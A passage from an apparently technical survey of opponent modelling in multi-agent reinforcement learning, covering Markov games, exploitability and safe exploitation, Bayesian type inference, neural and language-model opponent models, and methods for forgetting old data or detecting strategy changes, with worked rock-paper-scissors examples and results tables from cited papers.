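# Updating opponent models in multi-agent learning as new adversarial strategies appear

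## What changes when an agent learns among other learning agents?

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning that studies programs learning at the same time in a shared environment. The programs may compete, as in poker, or work together, as robot soccer teammates do, and often they do some of both. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) gives further examples, including electric vehicles that draw on one power grid and patrols that protect wildlife. In each case, a program's results depend on what the others do, and the others may change their behaviour. One way to cope is opponent modelling, in which a program estimates how the others behave and revises the estimate as they act. The estimate is least reliable when another program adopts a strategy that nobody has seen before.

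### Agents, policies and Markov games

An agent is a program that observes its environment, acts, and receives a reward, which is a numerical score for the result. Its policy is the fixed or learned rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Game theorists call this a "strategy". A policy may always pick the same action in a given situation or choose randomly among several. In reinforcement learning, the agent improves its policy by trial and error, making actions that led to high reward more likely.

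In this field, "opponent" means any other agent whose behaviour matters, including a partner. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) explains that much of the early work dealt with competitive games such as chess, and the term remained in use.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley defined it in 1953 and proved that it has a stationary equilibrium, as Solan and Vieille (2015) recount in *Stochastic games*. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, applied it to learning agents. A Markov game with $N$ agents has these parts:

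- a set of states $S$, the possible situations;
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$, so that one choice from every agent makes up a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R_i(s, a)$ for each agent;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

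At each step all agents choose at once, the environment moves to a new state, and each agent receives its own reward. Write $\pi_i$ for agent $i$'s policy and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else. Agent $i$ tries to maximise its expected return,

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is its reward at step $t$. In the partially observable version, each agent sees only part of the state, as a poker player sees only some of the cards.

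The rewards determine the type of game. In a zero-sum game the rewards add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss. In a fully cooperative game all agents receive the same reward. General-sum games put no restriction on the rewards, and they include most situations outside board games and cards, since agents usually share some interests but not others.

### Why the environment will not hold still

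With only one agent, a Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning. That model assumes stationarity: the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of consequences. A second agent can break the assumption even if the rules of the game never change. From agent $i$'s point of view, the probability of reaching $s'$ after its own action $a_i$ is

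$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

The others' policies sit inside the sum. If those policies are fixed, $T_i$ is fixed too, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that single-agent methods then suffice. If the others learn, $T_i$ drifts. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, express the consequence as an inequality between two successive rounds of learning, $k$ and $k+1$:

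$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{k}) \neq J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{k+1}).$$

Agent $i$ has changed nothing, and its expected return has moved anyway. This is non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem.

Guarantees for single-agent learning depend on a stationary environment, and opponents that learn make the environment change. Q-learning, a widely used method, estimates the value of each action in each state and adjusts its estimates slightly after every reward. The estimates provably converge to the right values if the environment is stationary, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. Shrinking adjustments average out noise, but they also make the agent slower to react to changes in its opponents the longer it has trained, and much of what it has stored reflects strategies its opponents no longer use.

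Agents that lose a guarantee can still perform well in practice. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning), Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) note that agents that treat the others as part of the environment have performed well on a benchmark built from the video game StarCraft. But there is no general reason to expect such agents to perform well.

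It is also harder to define what the agent should learn. Stefano Albrecht, in *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* (2021), objects to papers that describe the goal only as each agent maximising its own return. Nobody can tell whether a policy achieves that goal until the other agents' policies are specified. Game theory offers several ways to complete the definition.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

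A best response is a policy that earns the most against given policies of the others:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always playing rock averages 0 and always playing scissors averages −0.25, so paper is the best response.

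Now the opponent switches to scissors. The agent that always plays paper loses 1 every round, four times what it had been gaining. Its estimate of the opponent and its arithmetic were correct, but fitting its play to that opponent's earlier strategy left it vulnerable to a different one.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies $\pi^*$ in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone:

$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \geq J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i.$$

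In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy secures at least a fixed amount on average, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, and the equilibrium policy earns only 0 even against bad players. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives the extreme example of an opponent that always plays rock. Equilibrium play still earns nothing on average against this opponent, while always playing paper would earn 1 a round.

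Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that security. For a two-player zero-sum game, Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define it as

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_i) = \max_{\pi_j} J_j(\pi_i, \pi_j) - v_j^*,$$

where $j$ is the opponent and $v_j^*$ is what $j$ earns when both sides play an equilibrium. The equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors has exploitability 0, the rock-heavy opponent 0.25, and always-paper 1, the worst possible. Compromises exist. An agent that plays paper a fifth of the time and the equilibrium policy otherwise gains 0.05 a round from the rock-heavy opponent and risks at most 0.2. In this game, mixing the two policies in that way always risks four times what it gains, so the agent can choose how much to expose itself but cannot improve the terms.

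Littman's 1994 experiment shows that a policy's results against ordinary opponents reveal little about how exploitable it is. He built a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid and trained policies for a million steps each, some with Q-learning and others with minimax-Q, his variant that chooses the policy with the best worst case. He then tested each policy against a random player, a simple hand-built player, and a challenger trained specifically to beat it.

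| Learning method and training opponent | Won against random player | Won against hand-built player | Won against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, another Q-learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| Minimax-Q, random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, another minimax-Q learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |

The results against the random player are almost identical and do not predict the results against the challengers. Littman attributes even the 76.3% against the hand-built player to luck, because the policy happened to contain a perfect defence against that opponent. The zeros somewhat overstate the general point, because Q-learning produces policies that do not randomise, and in this game every such attack has a perfect block. The minimax-Q policies should in theory have broken even, and Littman explains the shortfall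 by training that had not converged.

Researchers also train a challenger to estimate exploitability in games too large to analyse exactly. An exact calculation has to go through the whole tree of possible play, and Go has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, fix one player's policy, which turns the game into a single-agent problem. The environment is then stationary, as it is not when opponents are learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a best response.

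This estimate is a lower bound on exploitability, because a trained attacker can do no better than the true best response and may miss flaws. In Leduc poker, a game small enough to compute exploitability exactly, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that found about 93% of the true figure for one learned policy. In a much larger poker game, their attacker found only 69% of the exploitability of a player that always calls, which is a very crude strategy.

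Exploitability can also be too blunt a measure. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with a single losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win. This seems to us the more useful measure for any system that faces real attackers.

### Updating a model and retraining a policy

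An agent whose opponent has changed can respond in two ways that are easy to confuse.

An agent can update an explicit model of its opponent. Albrecht and Stone describe such a model as a function that takes in part of the history of play and predicts, for instance, the opponent's next action, type or goals. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, $\hat{\pi}_{-i} = m(h_t)$, where the model $m$ turns the history $h_t$ into an estimate of the other agents' policies. The agent responds to this estimate, so its play changes when new evidence changes the estimate.

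Developers can instead retrain the agent's own policy against the new opponent, which doesn't require a separate estimate of that opponent. The agent plays many more games against the new behaviour, and training adjusts the policy's parameters until the agent does better.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between adapting during play and retraining. Suppose an agent counts its opponent's moves and plays the best response to the totals. After 100 rounds it has seen 50 rocks, 25 papers and 25 scissors, and has played paper throughout, for a net gain of 25 points. The opponent then switches to scissors. The agent needs to see 13 of them before rock looks better than paper, and by then it has lost 13 points. How much it loses while adapting depends on how quickly its estimate changes. A retrained agent would instead practise against a scissors player, or a copy of one, and learn to play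 rock before returning to the game. But someone first has to notice the new opponent and obtain it for training, and whether the agent still copes with the old opponent depends on what else the training included.

The boundary between explicit opponent modelling and retraining is not perfectly sharp. The system in *In-Context Exploiter*, for example, adapts to its opponent from the history of play without changing its parameters, and an agent can also combine explicit modelling with retraining. The distinction still matters because most of the experiments on repeated attack and defence, in Go and with language models, retrain a policy. They do not directly show whether an opponent model would have kept up with the same attackers.

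### What "safe" means

Research on games mostly uses "safe" for bounded loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) traces the idea to McCracken and Bowling, who call a policy $\varepsilon$-safe if its worst-case result is within $\varepsilon$ of the value of the game:

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \geq v_i^* - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi_{-i}.$$

The condition covers every opposing policy, including strategies nobody has seen yet, so the agent does not have to predict them. It does not cover moves the game's designer left out of the model.

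The bound on exploitability matters most when an opponent sets out to mislead. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an opponent that plays one way at first, waits for the agent to form a model, and then exploits the agent's response to it. Li and Huang tested this in Leduc poker. Their opponent at first departed strongly from equilibrium play, with errors spread across many decisions and no single obvious blunder. Once the agent began to exploit those errors, the opponent switched to a best response. The agent lost an average of 1.25 chips a hand without the bound and 0.009 with it. Both versions detected errors the same way, so the improvement came from the bound rather than a better model. Checking exploitability requires computing an exact best response, which is quick in a game as small as Leduc poker but impossible in Go.

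Bounding each agent's losses does not ensure a good joint outcome when agents have interests in common. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A player that defects always gets at least 1, which is the most either player can guarantee itself. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium. Two agents that defect are therefore both safe in the bounded-loss sense, but together they get 2 when they could have had 6. People outside the game may fare even worse, because their losses count only if a designer included them in the rewards. For example, two pricing programs that keep prices high would both earn excellent returns while customers pay more.

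Safety among learning agents has two requirements. Each agent's loss must stay bounded against strategies it has not yet met, and the agents' combined behaviour must not harm people or the group as a whole. An agent can meet the first requirement on its own by limiting how far it departs from cautious play, but the second depends on what all the agents do together.

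## How does an agent build a model of the others?

Methods of opponent modelling differ mainly in what they predict, from the opponent's next action to its beliefs about the agent. In *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, Nashed and Zilberstein (2022) observe that nearly all of this research assumes a more accurate model will produce better play, and that few papers test this assumption. Many report only how often the predictions were right. An accurate prediction can be of little use if the agent has no time to compute a good reply, or if exploiting a weakness immediately alerts the opponent to it.

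### Counting actions

The oldest method is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 as a way of computing equilibria. The agent counts how often opponent $j$ has taken each action, treats the frequencies as $j$'s policy, and plays a best response to them:

$$\hat{\pi}_j(a) = \frac{n_j(a)}{\sum_b n_j(b)},$$

where $n_j(a)$ is the number of times $j$ has chosen $a$. The rock-paper-scissors player that counted its opponent's moves was using this method.

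A single tally misses any pattern in the order of play. An opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors produces equal counts, so it looks like an equilibrium player, even though an agent that noticed the cycle could beat it every round. The agent can find the cycle by keeping a separate tally for each possible previous move by the opponent. But the number of tallies grows quickly as the agent looks further back. Counting both players' moves, one round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes, so an agent that looks back three rounds needs $9^3 = 729$ tallies, most of which will stay empty for a long time.

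Albrecht and Stone describe several ways around this. The agent can search for the shortest stretch of history that still predicts well, reuse predictions from similar situations, or fit a compact model such as a small automaton. In poker, Ganzfried and Sandholm start the model at an equilibrium strategy and gradually shift it towards the opponent's observed action frequencies, so in the early hands the agent prepares for a competent opponent rather than an arbitrary one.

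### Choosing among known types

An agent that counts its opponents' actions has almost no data when it meets a new one. If it already has descriptions of the players it might meet, it only has to work out which one it is facing. Each description, or type, is a policy that gives a probability for every action after any history. Experts can write the types by hand, or the agent can keep models it learned from earlier opponents.

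The agent begins with a prior probability for each type $\theta$. After seeing the opponent take action $a_j$, it applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid h_t, a_j) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_t)\, P(\theta \mid h_t)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi_{\theta'}(a_j \mid h_t)\, P(\theta' \mid h_t)}.$$

Suppose there are two types of rock-paper-scissors player. Type A plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Type B plays every move a third of the time. The agent considers them equally likely, and then the opponent plays rock three times in a row. The probability of type A rises from 50% to 60% after the first rock and 69% after the second. After the third it is

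$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3} = \frac{27}{35} \approx 77\%.$$

To choose its move, the agent averages the two types' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. This gives the opponent about a 46% chance of playing rock and 27% each for paper and scissors, so paper is the best reply, with an expected gain of 0.19 points a round. An agent using fictitious play would also choose paper, but after three rocks it would predict a fourth with certainty and expect to gain one point.

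The list of types makes learning fast but limits what the agent can learn. Bayes' rule compares the types only with one another, so the agent can become almost certain of a type that describes the opponent badly. A similar type is often good enough, though. In a pursuit game on a grid, Barrett and colleagues found that an agent performed well without the true type on its list, as long as the list included a similar one. The prior also matters. Albrecht and Stone cite experiments in which it affected an agent's payoffs long after play began.

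An agent can also choose an action to learn the opponent's type from its reply. Besides the immediate loss, this probing can hurt the agent later, since the opponent may change its behaviour in response. To plan for that, the agent must look ahead through every possible reply and every resulting change of belief, which becomes unmanageable after a few steps.

Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that when players learn this way in a repeated game, their predictions come arbitrarily close to the truth and play approaches a Nash equilibrium, provided each player's beliefs give some probability to every course of play that can really occur. This condition is demanding, and later work by Foster and Young and by Nachbar identified games in which players cannot both predict each other correctly and play optimally given their predictions.

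### Learning the summary with a neural network

Researchers who use tallies have to decide which parts of the history matter, and those who use types have to list the possible types. Around 2016, researchers began using neural networks for both tasks.

He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started from a network that estimates the value of each action, as Q-learning does. They added a second network that takes in features of the opponent's behaviour, such as how often it has made each kind of move and what it did last, and compresses them into a short list of numbers. In one version this hidden summary sets the weights $w_k$ on several "expert" networks, each with its own estimate of what an action is worth:

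$$Q(s, a) = \sum_k w_k\, Q_k(s, a).$$

The arrangement resembles inference over types, except that the types are learned during training. The summary is trained only to increase reward, so the network never has to output a prediction of the opponent's next action, which makes the summary hard to inspect.

He and colleagues tested the system in a grid version of soccer against a scripted opponent that chose at random, before each game, whether to attack or defend. Against the attacker, an ordinary Q-network trained on this mixture averaged 0.811 a game, and the network with experts averaged 0.870. A network trained against the attacker alone averaged 0.897, which is roughly the upper limit. Against the defender, the opponent model brought no gain (0.486, compared with 0.498 without it). The benefit was therefore modest, and both of the opponent's modes had appeared in training.

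Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network to predict the behaviour of many agents by observing them. One part of the network summarises an agent's past episodes into a description of its character. Another summarises the current episode, and a third combines both summaries with the present situation to predict the agent's next action or which object it will take. The network learns general expectations from training on many agents, then adjusts them for each individual. Its predictions came close to the exact Bayesian answer for simple agents that acted at random according to fixed probabilities. It also learned to predict when agents that could see only part of their surroundings would act on false beliefs about where things were. However, the network was given a full view of the environment and did not take part in the game, so these experiments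 tested only how well it could predict.

A player usually cannot see what its opponent sees. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) addresses this with LIAM, a method that uses the opponent's private information only during training. An encoder network produces a summary from the agent's own observations and actions, and a decoder network tries to reconstruct the opponent's observations and actions from that summary. After training, the developers discard the decoder, and the agent's policy chooses actions using its own observation and the summary.

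In one of their test games, two agents must each reach a landmark of their own colour, but each sees only the other's colour, so they have to signal. In one episode, an agent's summary at first indicated the wrong colour, and the agent set off for the wrong landmark. It kept sending different messages and watching how its partner moved, and after about ten steps it turned towards the right landmark. Across episodes, the decoder could recover the agent's own colour from the summary more than 90% of the time by about the tenth step.

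In all three test games, LIAM's returns were closer to those of an agent that could see the other's observations and actions throughout than to those of an agent with no explicit model. A simpler network that only identified which of ten policies it was facing did nearly as well in the colour game, where the policies differed sharply, but worse in the other two, where it couldn't tell them apart. Papoudakis and colleagues trained and evaluated LIAM with the same ten fixed policies, and they leave opponents that deliberately deceive the model to future work.

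Later research has loosened some of these restrictions. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) adapts LIAM to a setting in which every agent is learning at once. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a system that goes further in using the model to choose actions. It retrieves records of how teammates and opponents have behaved, and another network uses these records to set the parameters of the agent's policy. They report that the system outperforms earlier methods with unfamiliar teammates and opponents in three families of games.

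### Modelling what the other believes

An opponent may also be modelling the agent. Recursive methods handle this by simulating the opponent's reasoning. The agent predicts what the opponent would do given what the opponent expects of the agent. To do this, the agent must guess what the opponent thinks the agent expects, and so on. The programmer stops the regress at a fixed depth by assuming simple behaviour at the last level, such as random play.

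A guessing game illustrates the levels. Everyone in a large group picks a number from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 80% of the average wins. Players who pick at random average about 50. Someone who expects this picks 40, someone who expects everyone to pick 40 picks 32, and the next level picks about 26. Reasoning one level ahead of the others helps a player win, but reasoning many levels ahead does not. If the rest of the group picks 40, the target is about 32. A player who picks 32 wins, but one who reasons two levels further and picks 20 is farther from the target than everyone else.

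Albrecht and Stone cite an analysis by Camerer and colleagues, which found that human players reason to an average depth of about 1.5. De Weerd and colleagues had artificial agents play one another in repeated rock-paper-scissors and in negotiation, and found no significant benefit from reasoning beyond depth two.

The most general recursive model is the interactive POMDP, in which an agent keeps probabilities over the state of the world and over the other agents' models, some of which contain models of the agent itself. With five candidate models at each of three levels, the agent already has 125 chains of reasoning to follow. Nashed and Zilberstein note that the computation probably grows doubly exponentially even under simplifying assumptions, and most researchers use approximations. Recursive methods also usually assume that the opponent chooses optimally given its beliefs, a strong assumption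 about people and many programs.

### Structured models for language-model agents

A large language model can guess at another player's reasoning in ordinary words, without training for the game. But these guesses have no fixed form, so the model may overlook a relevant fact in one round and invent one in the next. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the language model build an explicit diagram of how the opponent decides, then use it to make predictions.

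The diagram's arrows run from what the agent can observe to the opponent's action. At first, every observation points directly to the action. After each round, the language model writes a short explanation of why the opponent might have acted as it did. A second step extracts any intermediate beliefs from the explanation and adds them to the diagram. The system merges beliefs that mean the same thing, counts how often each one recurs, and deletes the rarest.

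The language model predicts the opponent's next action by working through the graph in order, inferring each belief from the ones that lead to it. It can consult stored examples for that opponent from earlier rounds in which the final prediction was correct. Selecting examples this way is sensible but imperfect, since a correct prediction can rest on a mistaken account of the opponent's reasons. The agent then chooses its own action based on the prediction.

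In the guessing game, SOM won 53% of the time on average across several kinds of opponent. A prompting method based on recursive reasoning won 45%, and a plain language model 8%. Cao and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With a fixed graph | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate beliefs | 27.1% | 0.51 |
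| With rare beliefs deleted | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With stored examples (full system) | 25.3% | 0.61 |

The fixed graph achieved most of the full system's reduction in prediction error, but the win rate rose far more at the next step, when error fell by only about three points. This seems to support Nashed and Zilberstein's advice to judge a model by the play it leads to, since prediction error alone would have wrongly suggested that the fixed graph was the important component.

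Because the opponent model consists of a graph and written examples, another agent can load it. LLaMA-3-8B, a much smaller language model, won 7% of its games against one opponent when it reasoned on its own and 31% when it used an opponent model that SOM had built with the stronger GPT-4o. Cao and colleagues caution that the graph's arrows record dependencies that fit the observations and have not been verified as causes of the opponent's behaviour. In the main comparisons they also froze the graph after five practice episodes, so those win rates are weak evidence of how well SOM follows an opponent that changes. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

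### Modelling several opponents together

Keeping a separate model of each opponent, the obvious approach when there are several, can give badly wrong predictions of what they do together. Suppose two opponents each go left half the time and right half the time, but always go the same way. Separate models would give the correct probabilities for each opponent. But multiplying those probabilities gives a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that both go left, when the true chance is 50%. It also gives a 50% chance that the two split up, which never happens. An agent that needs the opponents to split, so that it can run between them, would expect to succeed half the time and would fail every time.

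A joint model avoids the error by assigning probabilities to combinations of actions. In the example, it would treat "both left" and "both right" as single events, each occurring half the time.

Separate models can still capture coordination based on something the agent sees. If both opponents only follow the ball, separate models that take the ball's position as input will predict them correctly. Joint models are needed when the opponents coordinate through something the agent can't see, such as a private message or a plan agreed beforehand.

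A joint model of the opponents grows quickly with their number. For ten opponents with five actions each, an agent needs 50 probabilities if it models them separately, but a joint model has to cover $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, joint actions. Albrecht and Stone describe a compromise in which the agent divides the others into small groups, models each group jointly and treats the groups as independent. When the opponents form a real team, knowledge of its roles and set plays can narrow the possibilities much further.

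An agent can take joint actions into account without having a joint model. The joint-action learners that Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998 learn a value for each combination of actions, and combine these values with fictitious-play counts of what the others do:

$$V_i(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} Q_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \hat{\pi}_j(a_j).$$

Multiplying the opponents' action probabilities in the final step treats their choices as independent. Such a learner could estimate its payoff exactly for the case where both opponents go left, and still wrongly put the chance of that case at 25%. Counting how often each combination of the opponents' actions occurs, instead of multiplying, would correct this.

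Other systems use information about all the agents during training only. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave each agent two networks. The actor chooses actions from the agent's own observations. The critic estimates how good those actions are, and during training it receives the observations and actions of every agent. This removes part of the moving-target problem. Once the critic knows what everyone did, the probability of the next state no longer depends on the policies that produced those actions:

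$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N).$$

The value of a joint action still depends on what the other agents will do afterwards, so the critic also needs their current policies. If these are unavailable, each agent can estimate the others' policies from their observed behaviour and refresh the estimates before each critic update.

After training, each agent plays using only its actor, with no critic and no explicit estimate of its opponents. A centralised critic therefore helps train a policy but does not help the agent revise its view of an opponent during play. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the algorithm of Lowe and colleagues is no longer widely used because newer methods often perform better, but that the idea of a critic that uses information from all agents has spread widely.

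### Inferring goals, and when it helps

Knowing an opponent's goal is sometimes more useful than knowing its next step. Goal recognition infers the goal by finding one for which the observed actions make sense. If a player collecting food steps east, it moves closer to food in the east and makes a trip to food in the west two steps longer. The step is therefore evidence for the eastern goal, and Bayes' rule can turn the difference in distance into a probability. Early systems matched actions against a library of known plans. Later ones use a planning program to find the shortest route to each possible goal. Most assume that the observed agent plans well and does not know that anyone is watching, but a competitive opponent may violate both assumptions.

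In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) tested whether inferring goals improves play. Two players collect food on an 11 × 11 grid. Each sees only the cells within two steps ("thick fog") or five steps ("thin fog"), and walls block the view. A piece of food is worth one point, split evenly if both players arrive together. One map has seven pieces scattered behind walls, and the other has five close together in the centre. Because the maps are symmetric, evenly matched players should each collect half the food (3.5 or 2.5 pieces), which Petran and Edelkamp call the game value.

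Petran and Edelkamp's opponent model takes up to 50 of the agent's past observations and produces a heatmap of the probability that each cell is the opponent's destination. To label the training data, the program looks up after each game which food the opponent actually reached and marks that cell as the opponent's goal during the steps leading up to it. The agent's Q-network then receives the heatmap as an extra map layer, alongside the walls, the food and the agent's own position. Petran and Edelkamp had to train the opponent model in advance on games between scripted players, because otherwise the early heatmaps were noise and the Q-network learned to ignore them permanently.

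They compared this agent with an otherwise identical baseline without the heatmap. Both trained against a greedy forager, which heads for the nearest food it knows of and gives up on food that the learner is closer to. On the scattered map, in the setting where both agents trained reliably, the agent with the heatmap recovered 95% of the game value in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog, compared with 77% and 88% for the baseline. On the dense map both recovered close to 100%, because a player that loses one piece of food there soon finds another.

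Petran and Edelkamp then blanked out the heatmap in the trained agent. They also tried two opponents the agent had not trained against: a simple forager that picks food at random, and a tracker that sees the whole map and races to the food nearest to the learner. The table gives the results on the scattered map, in pieces of food per game.

| Opponent | Fog | Agent with heatmap | Heatmap blanked | Lead over baseline | Lead when blanked |
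|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager | thick | 3.33 | 2.23 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy forager | thin | 3.50 | 3.02 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Simple forager | thick | 2.77 | 2.10 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Simple forager | thin | 2.81 | 2.57 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | thick | 2.09 | 1.71 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | thin | 2.29 | 2.17 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Against the foragers, blanking the heatmap eliminated the agent's lead in three of four cases, and it hurt performance more in thick fog, where the agent sees least. This suggests that the agent was using the predictions. But the drop may overstate their value, because the agent had never trained with a blank heatmap and the unfamiliar input could itself have disrupted its play.

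The heatmap also made training steadier, apart from any information it supplied during play. Petran and Edelkamp repeated the training with a less stable learning rule, which looks only one step ahead before relying on its own estimates. In thin fog on the scattered map, all three baseline runs ended below half the game value, and in thick fog one collapsed altogether. No run with the opponent model collapsed, and much of the model's advantage remained after blanking (0.84 of 1.50 pieces against the greedy forager in thin fog). Petran and Edelkamp do not establish whether the steadier training came from inferring goals or merely from giving the network a summary of past observations.

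The second possibility is worth taking seriously because the baseline received no such digest. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents a map of where they had last seen the food and the opponent, the average lead against the greedy forager fell from 0.96 pieces to 0.04 in thin fog, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog. A simple memory therefore provided most of the model's benefit in thin fog, where the agent could see reasonably far, and much less of it in thick fog. With three training runs per setting, the smaller differences in these experiments are not reliable.

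The lead almost disappeared against the tracker in the reliable setting. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that inferring a forager's goal tells the learner something about the map that it cannot see directly, whereas the tracker's goal depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows. The heatmap may still have shown the tracker approaching through thick fog, where the learner collected 0.37 fewer pieces of food when the heatmap was blanked. The tracker gave up about 2.2 pieces of its own food to deny the learner roughly one.

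This explanation is plausible, but the experiment allows another. The opponent model was trained in advance on games that included both kinds of forager but no trackers. The tracker was therefore the only one of the three opponents whose behaviour was new to the model, and the model's predictions about it may have been too inaccurate to be of much use.

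## How is the model updated when an opponent changes its strategy?

An opponent model describes how the opponent played while the agent was collecting data. If the opponent then changes its strategy, the agent first has to notice that the model's predictions have become less accurate. It must then work out whether it has met the new strategy before. If it has, it can reuse the old model and the response that worked against that strategy. If it hasn't, it has to fit a new model from very few observations, preferably without losing the old models, since the opponent may return to an earlier strategy.

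Most methods handle only some of these steps. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort them by how they deal with change: some ignore it, while others forget old data, prepare replies to a fixed set of opponents, learn new models, or reason about the opponent's reasoning. Forgetting is the simplest way to respond to change.

### Forgetting old data

Take again the rock-paper-scissors agent that has counted 50 rocks, 25 papers and 25 scissors in 100 rounds and is playing paper. This time the opponent switches to playing scissors half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. Paper now loses 0.25 points a round on average, while rock would gain 0.25. After $k$ more rounds, the agent expects rock to do better than paper once scissors minus papers exceeds rocks minus scissors:

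$$\left(25 + \tfrac{k}{2}\right) - \left(25 + \tfrac{k}{4}\right) > \left(50 + \tfrac{k}{4}\right) - \left(25 + \tfrac{k}{2}\right),$$

which gives $k > 50$. By then the agent has lost about 12.5 points. The delay is always half the length of the earlier history, so after 1,000 rounds against the first strategy it would be 500 rounds.

An agent that counts only the last 20 rounds stops playing paper about 7 rounds after the opponent changes strategy, and loses less than 2 points. But its estimates are noisier. While the opponent still favours rock, the agent plays something other than paper in about 23% of rounds with a 20-round sample, compared with 3% with a 100-round sample. Those mistakes lose it about 0.07 points a round, more than a quarter of what paper earns.

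The agent can also fade old data gradually:

$$\hat{\pi}_{t+1}(a) = (1-\eta)\,\hat{\pi}_t(a) + \eta\,\mathbb{1}[a_t = a],$$

where the last term is $\eta$ if the opponent just played $a$ and 0 otherwise. With $\eta = 0.05$ the agent leaves paper after about 8 rounds, and its estimates are as steady as a plain average over 39 rounds. That is a better bargain than the sharp cut-off, but the agent still pays for the noise whether or not the opponent ever changes. The best value of $\eta$ depends on how often opponents switch, which the agent rarely knows. Frequent switching also weakens what theory can promise: Liu, Luo and Zhang (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, prove a limit on losses that rises with the number of switches.

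### Detecting the change

An agent can instead keep a long memory while its predictions hold up and abandon it when they fail. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, do this with a running error for each policy the opponent might be following. If a policy gives probability $p(a)$ to the action the opponent just took, that policy's error for the step is $1 - p(a)$. Even the correct policy produces errors if it chooses randomly, so the method subtracts an allowance $d$ at each step:

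$$E \leftarrow E + (1 - p(a)) - d, \qquad d = \alpha \sum_b p(b)\,(1 - p(b)) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

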